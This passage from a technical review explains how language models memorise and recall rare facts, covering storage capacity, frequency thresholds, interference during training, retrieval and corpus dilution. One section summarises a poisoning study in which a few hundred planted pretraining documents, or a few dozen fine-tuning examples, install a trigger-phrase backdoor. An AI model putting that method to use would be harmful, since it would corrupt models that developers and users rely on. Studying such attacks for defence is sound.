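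Li also found that models of a given size have not become measurably better at recalling rare facts. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month at fixed size, with a confidence interval that includes zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Li argues that better training can make reasoning more efficient but can't compress arbitrary facts, since each parameter stores only a few bits. Li counts refusals as wrong answers, so the estimate may miss some improvement in knowledge if newer models decline to answer more often.

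### Famous subjects can have rare facts

Recall of a fact depends on how often the fact itself appeared, which can differ greatly from how often its subject appeared. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Li asked models for the names of places and institutions and for the years they were founded. For the most obscure ones, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time.

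Some kinds of fact are also repeated more often than others. Models knew the founding years of academic journals better than expected from the journals' prominence, and the founding years of towns worse than expected. A town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while most other pages about the town discuss its weather, sport or transport.

Recall of facts about a person also depends on how distinctive their name is. Li asked models about 345 computer scientists and found that citation counts and a related measure, the h-index, together explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised them. At similar citation counts, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 23% of the time, compared with 45% for those with distinctive names. A document about a researcher is less useful if the model can't link it to the right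 person.

Li didn't count the training documents that state each fact, so this explanation is an inference. It fits what Kandpal and colleagues observed, that counting mentions of the subject alone fails for the rarest facts. It also means that a corpus can contain a lot of text about a subject but very little about a particular detail.

### Some facts are stored but hard to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with separate tests for storage and recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions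 without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and a reversed one which band played its first concert at that club. To pass the recall test, the model had to be right more than half the time on all four questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without *thinking* (writing out intermediate steps before answering), they failed to recall 25–33%. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. With thinking, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

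So at least for strong models, a low score on rare facts partly reflects difficulty recalling what they have learned. Kandpal and colleagues' curve measures recall and can't show how much their models had stored. This also matters when interpreting attempts to remove knowledge, since a model that fails a direct question may still answer it when given a more helpful prompt.

The storage test doesn't show that models store nearly everything that appears once on the web. A passage of about a hundred words can help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. Wikipedia is also an unusually favourable source. Developers tend to prioritise it, and other websites may copy or discuss its contents, so a fact from an unpopular page may still appear many times in training.

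### An old extrapolation and current models

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the BLOOM models' accuracy rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than $10^{18}$ parameters. In their introduction, they give $10^{15}$ as an example of the scale needed, and the estimates varied between models and datasets.

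Models with around a trillion parameters already recall many obscure facts. The third tier of Li's questions covers facts that a 7.6-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the best open-weight models now answer up to 97% of them correctly. On the sixth tier, which covers facts that a model with about a trillion parameters got wrong, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% with thinking turned off and 46.4% with it on. GPT-5.5, a closed model of unknown size, scored 67.4%. On the seventh tier, the best models scored only 22–28%, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses.

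In the test by Smith and colleagues, the same DeepSeek model scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

These tests use different questions from Kandpal and colleagues and don't count training documents, so they can't directly refute the old estimate. Still, a quadrillion parameters now looks like far more than a model needs to recall many of the facts that the BLOOM models missed. One reason may be that the line described models with a particular amount of training data. In 2022 the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Olmo 3 trained on nearly six trillion, and a larger corpus can contain more documents about the same fact. Kandpal and colleagues also didn't let the models think before answering,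 and accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one.

Kandpal and colleagues expected little from larger corpora. If each tenfold increase in relevant documents adds ten points, a fivefold increase would add only about 7. The same facts also tend to be rare in different corpora. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another general web collection would therefore mostly add text about things that are already common.

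Open-ended requests reveal larger gaps. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to list everything they knew about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, then compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. No model listed more than 35% of the reference facts. Among the ten open-weight models, a score combining accuracy and coverage rose with the logarithm of total parameters (correlation 0.85). The test measures what a model lists, which can be much less than it knows. For instance, in a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, perhaps because of safety training.

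In a smaller experiment, Giordano and Razniewski divided subjects into three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4 listed 34% of the reference facts for both the least popular and the middle group, and 47% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar rise. Llama 4 Scout stayed at about 9% at all three levels, even though it has 109 billion parameters. Popularity also made little difference for the smallest models that Smith and colleagues tested, which likewise recalled very little.

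### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to memorize a fact that it can read when answering. In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and gives them to the model with the question. Kandpal and colleagues used a standard keyword search to find three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. This improved GPT-Neo's accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all on questions about rare facts, which no longer had unusually low scores. The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency.

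One document can be enough for a model that uses retrieval, even if the model would have needed to see the fact many times to memorize it. Retrieval also limits what developers can achieve by filtering a corpus, because a model that can search the web may find a document that its developer removed from the training data.

Retrieval helps even when the model has already trained on the text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and gave them five retrieved passages per question. They measured how much the passages raised the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For the larger models, they compared passages from the model's own training data with passages from new documents. The training passages helped 72–92% as much as the new ones, so most of the gain came from having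 relevant text available while answering.

The retrieval collection didn't have to be very large either. Singh and colleagues tested collections with up to 20 tokens per model parameter, but with just one token per parameter, the median gain was 91% of the largest they observed. But these are averages over general tests of knowledge and reasoning. For a fact that appears in a single document, retrieval can help only if the collection includes that document and the search finds it.

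## Why do larger models learn rarer things?

A larger model has more room to store facts, which may help it recall rarer ones, but this doesn't explain why smaller models leave out rare facts in particular, or why training them for longer may not help. One explanation is that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful, and larger models learn more of the rarely useful ones. Another is that frequent text overwrites what a small model has learned from rare text, and that this happens less in a large model.

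### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much information models store. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random, so a model could get these details right only by memorizing them. One person's details hold about 47.6 bits of information, where one bit is the outcome of a fair coin toss. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, then used each model's loss on the names and details to calculate how many bits it had stored.

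With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of every depth and width stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At these rates, a billion-parameter model could hold the details of about 42 million people after 1,000 exposures to each, or 21 million after 100.

Most of these exposures were differently worded biographies of the same person. Models that saw a single version 1,000 times stored almost as much, but Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that such models can recite the text but can rarely answer questions about it. A mixture-of-experts model stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense one, even though it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. This fits Li's finding that total parameters predict recall of obscure facts better than active ones.

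Later studies got figures other than 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens and measured how much the models helped to compress those strings. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its family of small transformers. So 2 bits per parameter is a rough guide, and the true figure depends on the data and the training.

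Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained and tuned their models too little. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize a whole set of random facts. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to the 49,920 they tested. The total number of parameters grew much faster, because every entity had its own row in the embedding table, the part of a model that turns tokens into lists of numbers. For the largest set of facts, that table held 99% of the parameters. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

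Basareh and colleagues also tried sets in which some facts appeared far more often than others, following Zipf's law. The width the models needed grew in a similar way, so uneven frequencies alone needn't reduce what a model can store. But even the rarest fact appeared in every batch. Long gaps between exposures to a rare fact, which this experiment didn't have, may matter more.

Models can store only a tiny part of a web corpus. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that data.

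Useful facts take up much less space than the text that contains them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The BLOOM model that Kandpal and colleagues tested was 25 times larger, yet it answered only about a quarter of trivia questions correctly when its corpus had around ten relevant documents for each question. Lack of space can't be the only reason it missed the others, unless it filled most of its space with something else. Ten documents are also far fewer than the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li measured a storage capacity of 1 bit per parameter.

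### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate units called *quanta*. A quantum could be a single fact or a skill such as adding two numbers, and a model either has it or doesn't. Quanta vary in how many tokens they help to predict. The paper suggests that models learn the most frequently used quanta first and that larger models learn more quanta.

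This would explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as it gets larger, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. Suppose that the quantum at rank $k$ helps with a fraction $p_k$ of tokens, and that these fractions follow a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. On the tokens where a quantum helps, the average loss is $b$ before the model learns it and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has the average loss

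$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The last step replaces the sum with an integral, since $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the parameter count $P$, and the loss above $a$ falls as $P^{-\alpha}$. A power law in how often skills are useful has become a power law in the loss.

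Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of $\alpha = 0.083$ for six models in the Pythia family, all trained on the same text. At that value, a model ten times larger has only 17% less avoidable loss, because $10^{-0.083}$ is about 0.83. But it has learned ten times as many quanta, and its rarest quantum is about 12 times rarer than the smaller model's, so a small drop in average loss can hide how many rarer quanta a model has learned.

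The amount of data can also limit what a model learns. If a model needs $\tau$ examples to learn a quantum, then from $D$ training examples it learns only those quanta for which $Dp_k$ is at least $\tau$. Adding parameters doesn't help it learn the rest.

To check the argument, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that meets its assumptions. It has 500 tasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and each task is to decide whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd number of ones. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But the loss on each task dropped suddenly at a certain size, and the networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent.

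Results on real text fit the hypothesis less closely. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters and found some tokens on which the loss dropped suddenly at one size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several quanta. That may be right, but a single ability that improves gradually would produce the same curve, so the hypothesis is hard to test this way.

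The power law of frequencies is also an assumption. Brill (2024) proposes an origin for it in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Brill links neighbouring data points if the same function can handle both, and treats the pattern of links as random. At a critical density of links, the data forms many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster is a skill to learn. Above that density, one cluster dominates, and a larger model mostly approximates a single function more precisely instead of adding rare skills. For complex data at the critical density, the theory gives an $\alpha$ of 1, far from the measured 0.083. But the theory measures model size in effective degrees of freedom, and Brill leaves open how these relate to parameters.

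### How other data crowds out rare tasks

The quantization model assumes that networks learn in order of frequency but doesn't explain how training produces this order. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network hardly improved on the rare task until it had learned the common one. It then improved quickly, and the rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than ten times as long.

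They traced this to the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size, updates the network almost entirely for the common task while that task's gradients are larger. Once the network has learned the common task, those gradients shrink and the rare task determines most of the signs. In a simplified mathematical model, plain gradient descent did not show this effect, and Adam, the basis of most language-model training, fell between the two.

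In that experiment, the common task only delayed the rare one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that if a network is too small, it may never learn the rare task. They first study a simplified network that learns to predict numbers in a mixture of tasks. Each task depends on several features of the input, some more strongly than others, and no two tasks share a feature. All tasks go through a single layer of width $N$, which has room for $N$ features. The *utility* of a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by the strength of the feature:

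$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples that come from task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of that task's $j$-th feature. Learning a feature lowers the average loss by exactly its utility. The best network of width $N$ therefore keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose that 95% of examples come from one task and 5% from another, and that each task has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059, 0.038 and so on. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall, and the task's second-strongest feature ranks tenth.

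| Width | Common-task features kept | Rare-task features kept | Common-task signal captured | Rare-task signal captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 87% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 87% | 61% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 93% | 61% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 93% | 76% |

A network of width four learns nothing about the rare task, although it would capture 87% of that task's signal if trained on that task alone. Its fourth feature is one that makes up 4% of the common task's signal, instead of one that makes up 61% of the rare task's. Which features the network learns depends on the rare task's share of the data, not its number of examples, so data mixtures would have threshold frequencies below which a network doesn't learn a task.

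Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 tasks, and the results closely matched the rule. Tasks that didn't fit in a network remained unlearned even after a million steps, ten times the usual length of training. Complexity mattered as well as frequency, because a strong feature of a rare task can have higher utility than a weak feature of a more common one.

The rule describes the end of training. During training, a small network does learn a little from each rare example, then loses it again. In the simplest case, one neuron serves two tasks. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which it has turned away from the common task's direction and towards the rare task's. A rare example increases $\theta$ and a common example reduces it. After $G$ common examples in a row, with a learning rate of $\eta$, the remaining angle is

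$$\theta_G \approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.001, 88% of the angle remains after 64 common examples, but only 8% after 1,280. If the next rare example does not come until then, the neuron starts again almost from the beginning. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

A wider network can retain what it learns from rare examples because common tasks change its parameters only while it still makes errors on them. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks' signal that the network hasn't yet captured and $\lambda$ is the utility of the strongest common feature. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, which brings $\delta$ close to zero. Further training on those tasks then overwrites little of what the network has learned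 about the rare task, so each new rare example adds to that learning.

This also helps to explain a result from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on a mixture in which one-eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, with 100 exposures to each fact, and the rest was filler. When the filler repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as they did without any filler. When it described 100 million people, each appearing less than once on average, the models stored about 20 times fewer useful facts. A model soon learns the repeated filler facts, which then yield almost no gradient. Facts about the 100 million people keep producing large errors because the model hardly ever sees the same one again.

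Common facts may therefore do little harm to a moderately rare fact once the model has learned them. The more persistent interference comes from the many facts that are even rarer. More exposures to the useful facts helped. After 1,000 exposures to each one amid the filler, the models stored only 1.3 times less than they had after 100 exposures without filler. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography also helped, cutting the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses at the start of documents could have a similar effect in real corpora.

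### Tests in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained Olmo models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open corpus. They added examples of two artificial tasks that the corpus was unlikely to contain. For each task, they gave each of 100 randomly chosen tokens a number from 0 to 99, which they never showed to the models. Each example was two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two other tokens, showing whether the first number was smaller. In the modular addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. They trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

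The frequencies ranged from $7.8\times10^{-3}$, nearly 1% of the data, to $2.4\times10^{-8}$, or one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks at lower frequencies, as predicted. When the comparison task made up at least $2.4\times10^{-6}$ of the data, models that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were about equally good at the task, regardless of size. Larger models just improved faster at both. At $2.4\times10^{-7}$, or one example per batch, the smaller models at first did about as well on the task as larger models that were equally good at predicting ordinary text, but one after another they stopped improving on the task.

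On the comparison task, the larger models also reached high accuracy on pairs they had never seen. Huang and colleagues found that one of their models represented the tokens in order along a single direction in its internal state. When they moved one token to another's position along that direction, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time.

Results on modular addition were weaker. Only larger models that saw the task at higher frequencies showed *grokking*, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to get new ones right. In the other runs, the models at most memorized their training pairs. Huang and colleagues also compared how well models of different sizes represented the features needed for addition, but they did so with the task making up nearly 1% of the data. The evidence that size helps a model learn the general rule behind a truly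 rare task therefore comes mainly from the comparison task.

Huang and colleagues' spacing experiment tests forgetting most directly. Models saw one comparison example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task. So frequency alone doesn't determine how well a model learns a rare task. With 100 examples in every hundredth batch, larger models kept more of what they had learned until the next set arrived.

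A fact that appears only once is an extreme case of this, because the model must retain what it learned until the end of training with no later exposure to reinforce it. Huang and colleagues tested tasks whose examples share a pattern, so their results don't show how long a model would retain what it learned about a single fact.

They also measured gradient interference in the first-layer neurons with the largest task gradients, which had the strongest effect on the models' answers. They compared each gradient with the direction that would most improve the comparison task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of almost exactly zero (0.00008 ± 0.02). In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text kept pushing these neurons along the task's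 direction, largely at random. When a batch contained task examples, the large model's overall gradient had a small but steady similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02, while the small model's fluctuated widely.

These measurements fit the theory, but they cover only one task and one layer. Unrelated directions also tend to overlap less in a larger space, so wider models would show lower similarities in any case. This is consistent with the explanation from Huang and colleagues, who attribute the small model's interference to such chance overlaps. But showing that the overlaps cause the forgetting would require removing them from a small model and checking whether it then learned the rare task.

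### Other explanations

Huang and colleagues present interference as one reason among several. Another is *expressivity*, the range of functions a model can represent. A small model may be unable to represent a complicated skill at all. But expressivity can't explain the results in the simplified networks, because each of them could learn any one of the tasks by itself. Developers can also often teach a small language model a skill after pretraining that it failed to learn during pretraining. The small network lacks room for all the tasks at once. Interference therefore depends on limited storage. The size of the network determines how many features fit, and competition during training determines which ones it stores.

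Larger models may also have better *sample efficiency*, meaning that they learn more from each example. This is enough to explain the results at the higher frequencies, where size only made learning faster. To argue that it isn't always enough, Huang and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss of a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

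More data shrinks only the last term. Even with unlimited data, a small model's loss stays $A/P^{\alpha}$ above $L_0$, and this gap can be larger than a much larger model's entire gap after ordinary training. But the formula comes from finite training runs and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, may not hold in the limit. Their million-step runs used only the simplified network, and they didn't test language models that had more than about 4 billion parameters or were trained for unusually long. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that Olmo models learn in ordinary pretraining, so much rarer tasks might behave differently.

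A network of width $N$ may store more than $N$ features through superposition, the overlapping storage behind Smith and colleagues' recall formula. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares two regimes in a small artificial network. With little superposition, the loss depends on the total frequency of the features the network hasn't learned, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap and falls roughly as a power of the width, however common or rare the features are.

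Language models may be closer to strong superposition. If features point in nearly random directions, the loss should be inversely proportional to the model's width, which is an exponent of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open-weight language models. It cautions that a similar exponent doesn't prove that overlap between features is the cause.

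If models learn features in an all-or-nothing way, a small model has no representation of a rare fact below the cut-off, whereas if features overlap, it may have a faint one that is usually lost in the noise. Overlap would fit more easily with the finding of Calderon and colleagues that strong models store many rare facts they fail to recall when asked directly.

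## How few examples are enough, and does their share of the corpus matter?

If frequent text overwrites what a model learns from rare text, then adding frequent text should increase the number of rare examples the model needs. Experimental results are mixed. In some experiments, a fixed number of rare examples has much the same effect regardless of how much other text the corpus contains. In others, the same number has less effect in a larger corpus, or no effect when the examples make up too small a share of it.

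Suppose that 50 pages state a fact and a developer adds a trillion tokens about other things to the corpus. A model can still learn the fact if only the number of pages matters, but it may no longer learn it if their share of the corpus matters.

### The same number of documents at every size

The main evidence on how many examples are enough comes from a security experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish output. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal after an earlier model, makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents.

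Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold drop in share. Training the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual number of tokens varied the share fourfold at a fixed model size, and the results were again similar.

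The experiments tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the number needed could still vary up to 2.5-fold between models. That limit rules out a number that grows in proportion to the corpus, but not one that grows slowly. The documents were long, at 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, far more than 250 sentences about a minor poet.

In fine-tuning too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of them planted to make it switch language after a trigger. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough to make the model switch in more than 80% of tests. The learning rate made a larger difference than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the rate 16-fold cut the number of planted examples needed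 from 90 to 20.

The researchers studied only a few simple behaviours, and further training on ordinary data weakened them.

### Models become faster at memorizing

A model may need fewer exposures to rarer text, because much of that text appears late in training, when the model has become better at memorizing. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random 100-bit strings whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. They counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, and recorded how many times the string had appeared in training by then.

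The number of presentations a model needed to memorize a string fell with the string's frequency rank $k$ as $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ was about 0.7 for 12-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models. At 0.7, a string 100 times rarer than another needs about 25 times fewer presentations. But those presentations come 100 times less often, so the model still takes about four times as long to memorize the rarer string.

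Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a memorization rate that grows during training as $t^\beta$. The total amount a model could have memorized by time $t$ then grows as $t^{\beta+1}$, and a string with share $p_k$ receives a fraction $p_k$ of it. The model has memorized the string at the time $\tau_k$ when that amount reaches 100 bits. Since $p_k \propto 1/k$,

$$\tau_k \propto k^{1/(\beta+1)}, \qquad n_k = p_k\tau_k \propto k^{-\beta/(\beta+1)},$$

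where $n_k$ is the number of presentations needed. Setting $\alpha = \beta/(\beta+1)$ gives a $\beta$ of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models, so memorization speeds up sharply.

To test this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after one presentation. They call this *meta-memorization* and attribute it partly to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text and learn a reusable way to identify the current string. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, store the strings themselves. After the switch the model forgot the original strings, but restoring its old feed-forward layers raised accuracy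 on them above chance again.

Below a certain rank, which was lower for larger models, the number of presentations stopped falling. The experiment tested only exact repetitions of random bits, not facts in new wording.

Evidence from ordinary language is harder to interpret. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests whether models use rare words correctly and reports that they beat chance even on words that appeared only once in training. The models may have learned these words from a single update, or they may have guessed the meanings from familiar word fragments.

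### When thousands of exposures are not enough

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found cases where even a very large number of examples is not enough. They trained models on educational web text mixed with invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, then had the models complete sentences about details such as each person's birth date and employer.

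A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing from them when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the data, but 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. When the share was fixed, accuracy also jumped once models passed a certain size.

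Longer training didn't remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens with biographies at 20%, so it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the biographies' share would double the training needed. The training needed roughly followed this pattern for shares above 40%, but grew much faster as the share fell below that.

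The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters can store. Gu and colleagues argue that the model used its capacity for web text instead because learning web text lowered its average loss more than learning the biographies would have.

They compare this to packing a knapsack. Suppose that a model with capacity $M$ (in bits) has a loss on web text of $C + AM^{-a}$. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by about $aAM^{-(a+1)}$. One bit spent on a fact that makes up a fraction $f$ of the training data lowers the loss by about $f$. The model should learn the fact only if

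$$f > f_{\text{threshold}} \propto M^{-(a+1)}.$$

This resembles the utility rule of Huang and colleagues, with capacity in bits instead of features. It also explains the abrupt change, since all the biographies are equally frequent and so become worth storing at the same point.

Gu and colleagues measured $a$ from the loss on web text and got 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the threshold. They then trained models on biographies of varying frequency and found an exponent of 1.152, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also tested three families of open-weight models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. The threshold again fell roughly as a power of model size, though at different rates.

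By the same argument, discarding some facts can increase the number a model learns. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing, even when they made up 30% of the training data. Gu and colleagues then kept a random subset of the people and showed the model each of them more often. Accuracy rose to 24% when they kept a quarter of the people and to 40% when they kept 56%, but it fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5%, because the facts about each person had again become too rare.

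Real corpora should show less abrupt changes, because their facts vary in frequency and difficulty. Each fact could still have its own threshold.

### The same text in a larger corpus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution more directly. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, each between 1 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained some models on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion, with the same insertions in both.

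The 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus on nearly every test when the number of copies was the same. It needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model.

A single copy of a passage had little detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues used the model's loss on each passage to try to tell those they had inserted from similar ones they had left out. For passages from little-read books, they scored 0.54 with one copy, 0.73 with 16 and 0.996 with 64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

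Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found the same kind of dilution with benchmark questions. They measured how much better a model did on questions in its training data than on similar questions it had not seen. Including 12 copies of each question raised a 124-million-parameter model's accuracy by 18 percentage points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. When it trained on 15 times the optimal number, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

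### Tokens per parameter

Model size explains much of the apparent conflict. Wei and colleagues enlarged the corpus but not the model, while Souly and colleagues enlarged both together in their main comparison.

Bordt and colleagues did it both ways. When they kept the corpus at 7 billion tokens, a larger model gained more from the same number of copies. With four copies, the gain was 5 points for 124 million parameters and 20 points for 1.6 billion. When they instead kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, these two effects worked against each other:

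| Parameters | Training tokens (approximate) | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 points | 25.2 points |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 points | 32.1 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |

The questions' share of the data fell about 13-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the gain did not shrink.

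Forgetting seems to depend on the same ratio. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions partway through the training of two earlier Olmo models, then continued with ordinary text. The model with 5.9 times as many parameters took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the questions to the same degree.

Gu and colleagues' threshold share is also compatible with a near-constant count if corpora grow in proportion to model size. A fact with share $f$ in a corpus of $D$ tokens supplies about $fD$ tokens of text. If $D$ is proportional to model size $M$, the amount of text needed to reach the threshold scales as $M^{-1.152} \times M = M^{-0.152}$. Over the 22-fold increase in model size in Souly and colleagues' experiment, that amount would fall by a little over a third.

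Many current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, for example, used about 850 in pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested pretraining from scratch only up to about 40 tokens per parameter, so their results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough at Olmo 3's ratio. The dilution experiments suggest that more could be needed.

### One association or many facts

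Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Souly and colleagues found that a fourfold change in the planted documents' share of the corpus had little effect at a fixed model size. Another difference is that their planted documents all taught the same association, whereas each biography in Gu and colleagues' experiment contained different facts. Learning the one association takes up little of a model's capacity and helps it predict text in all 250 documents.

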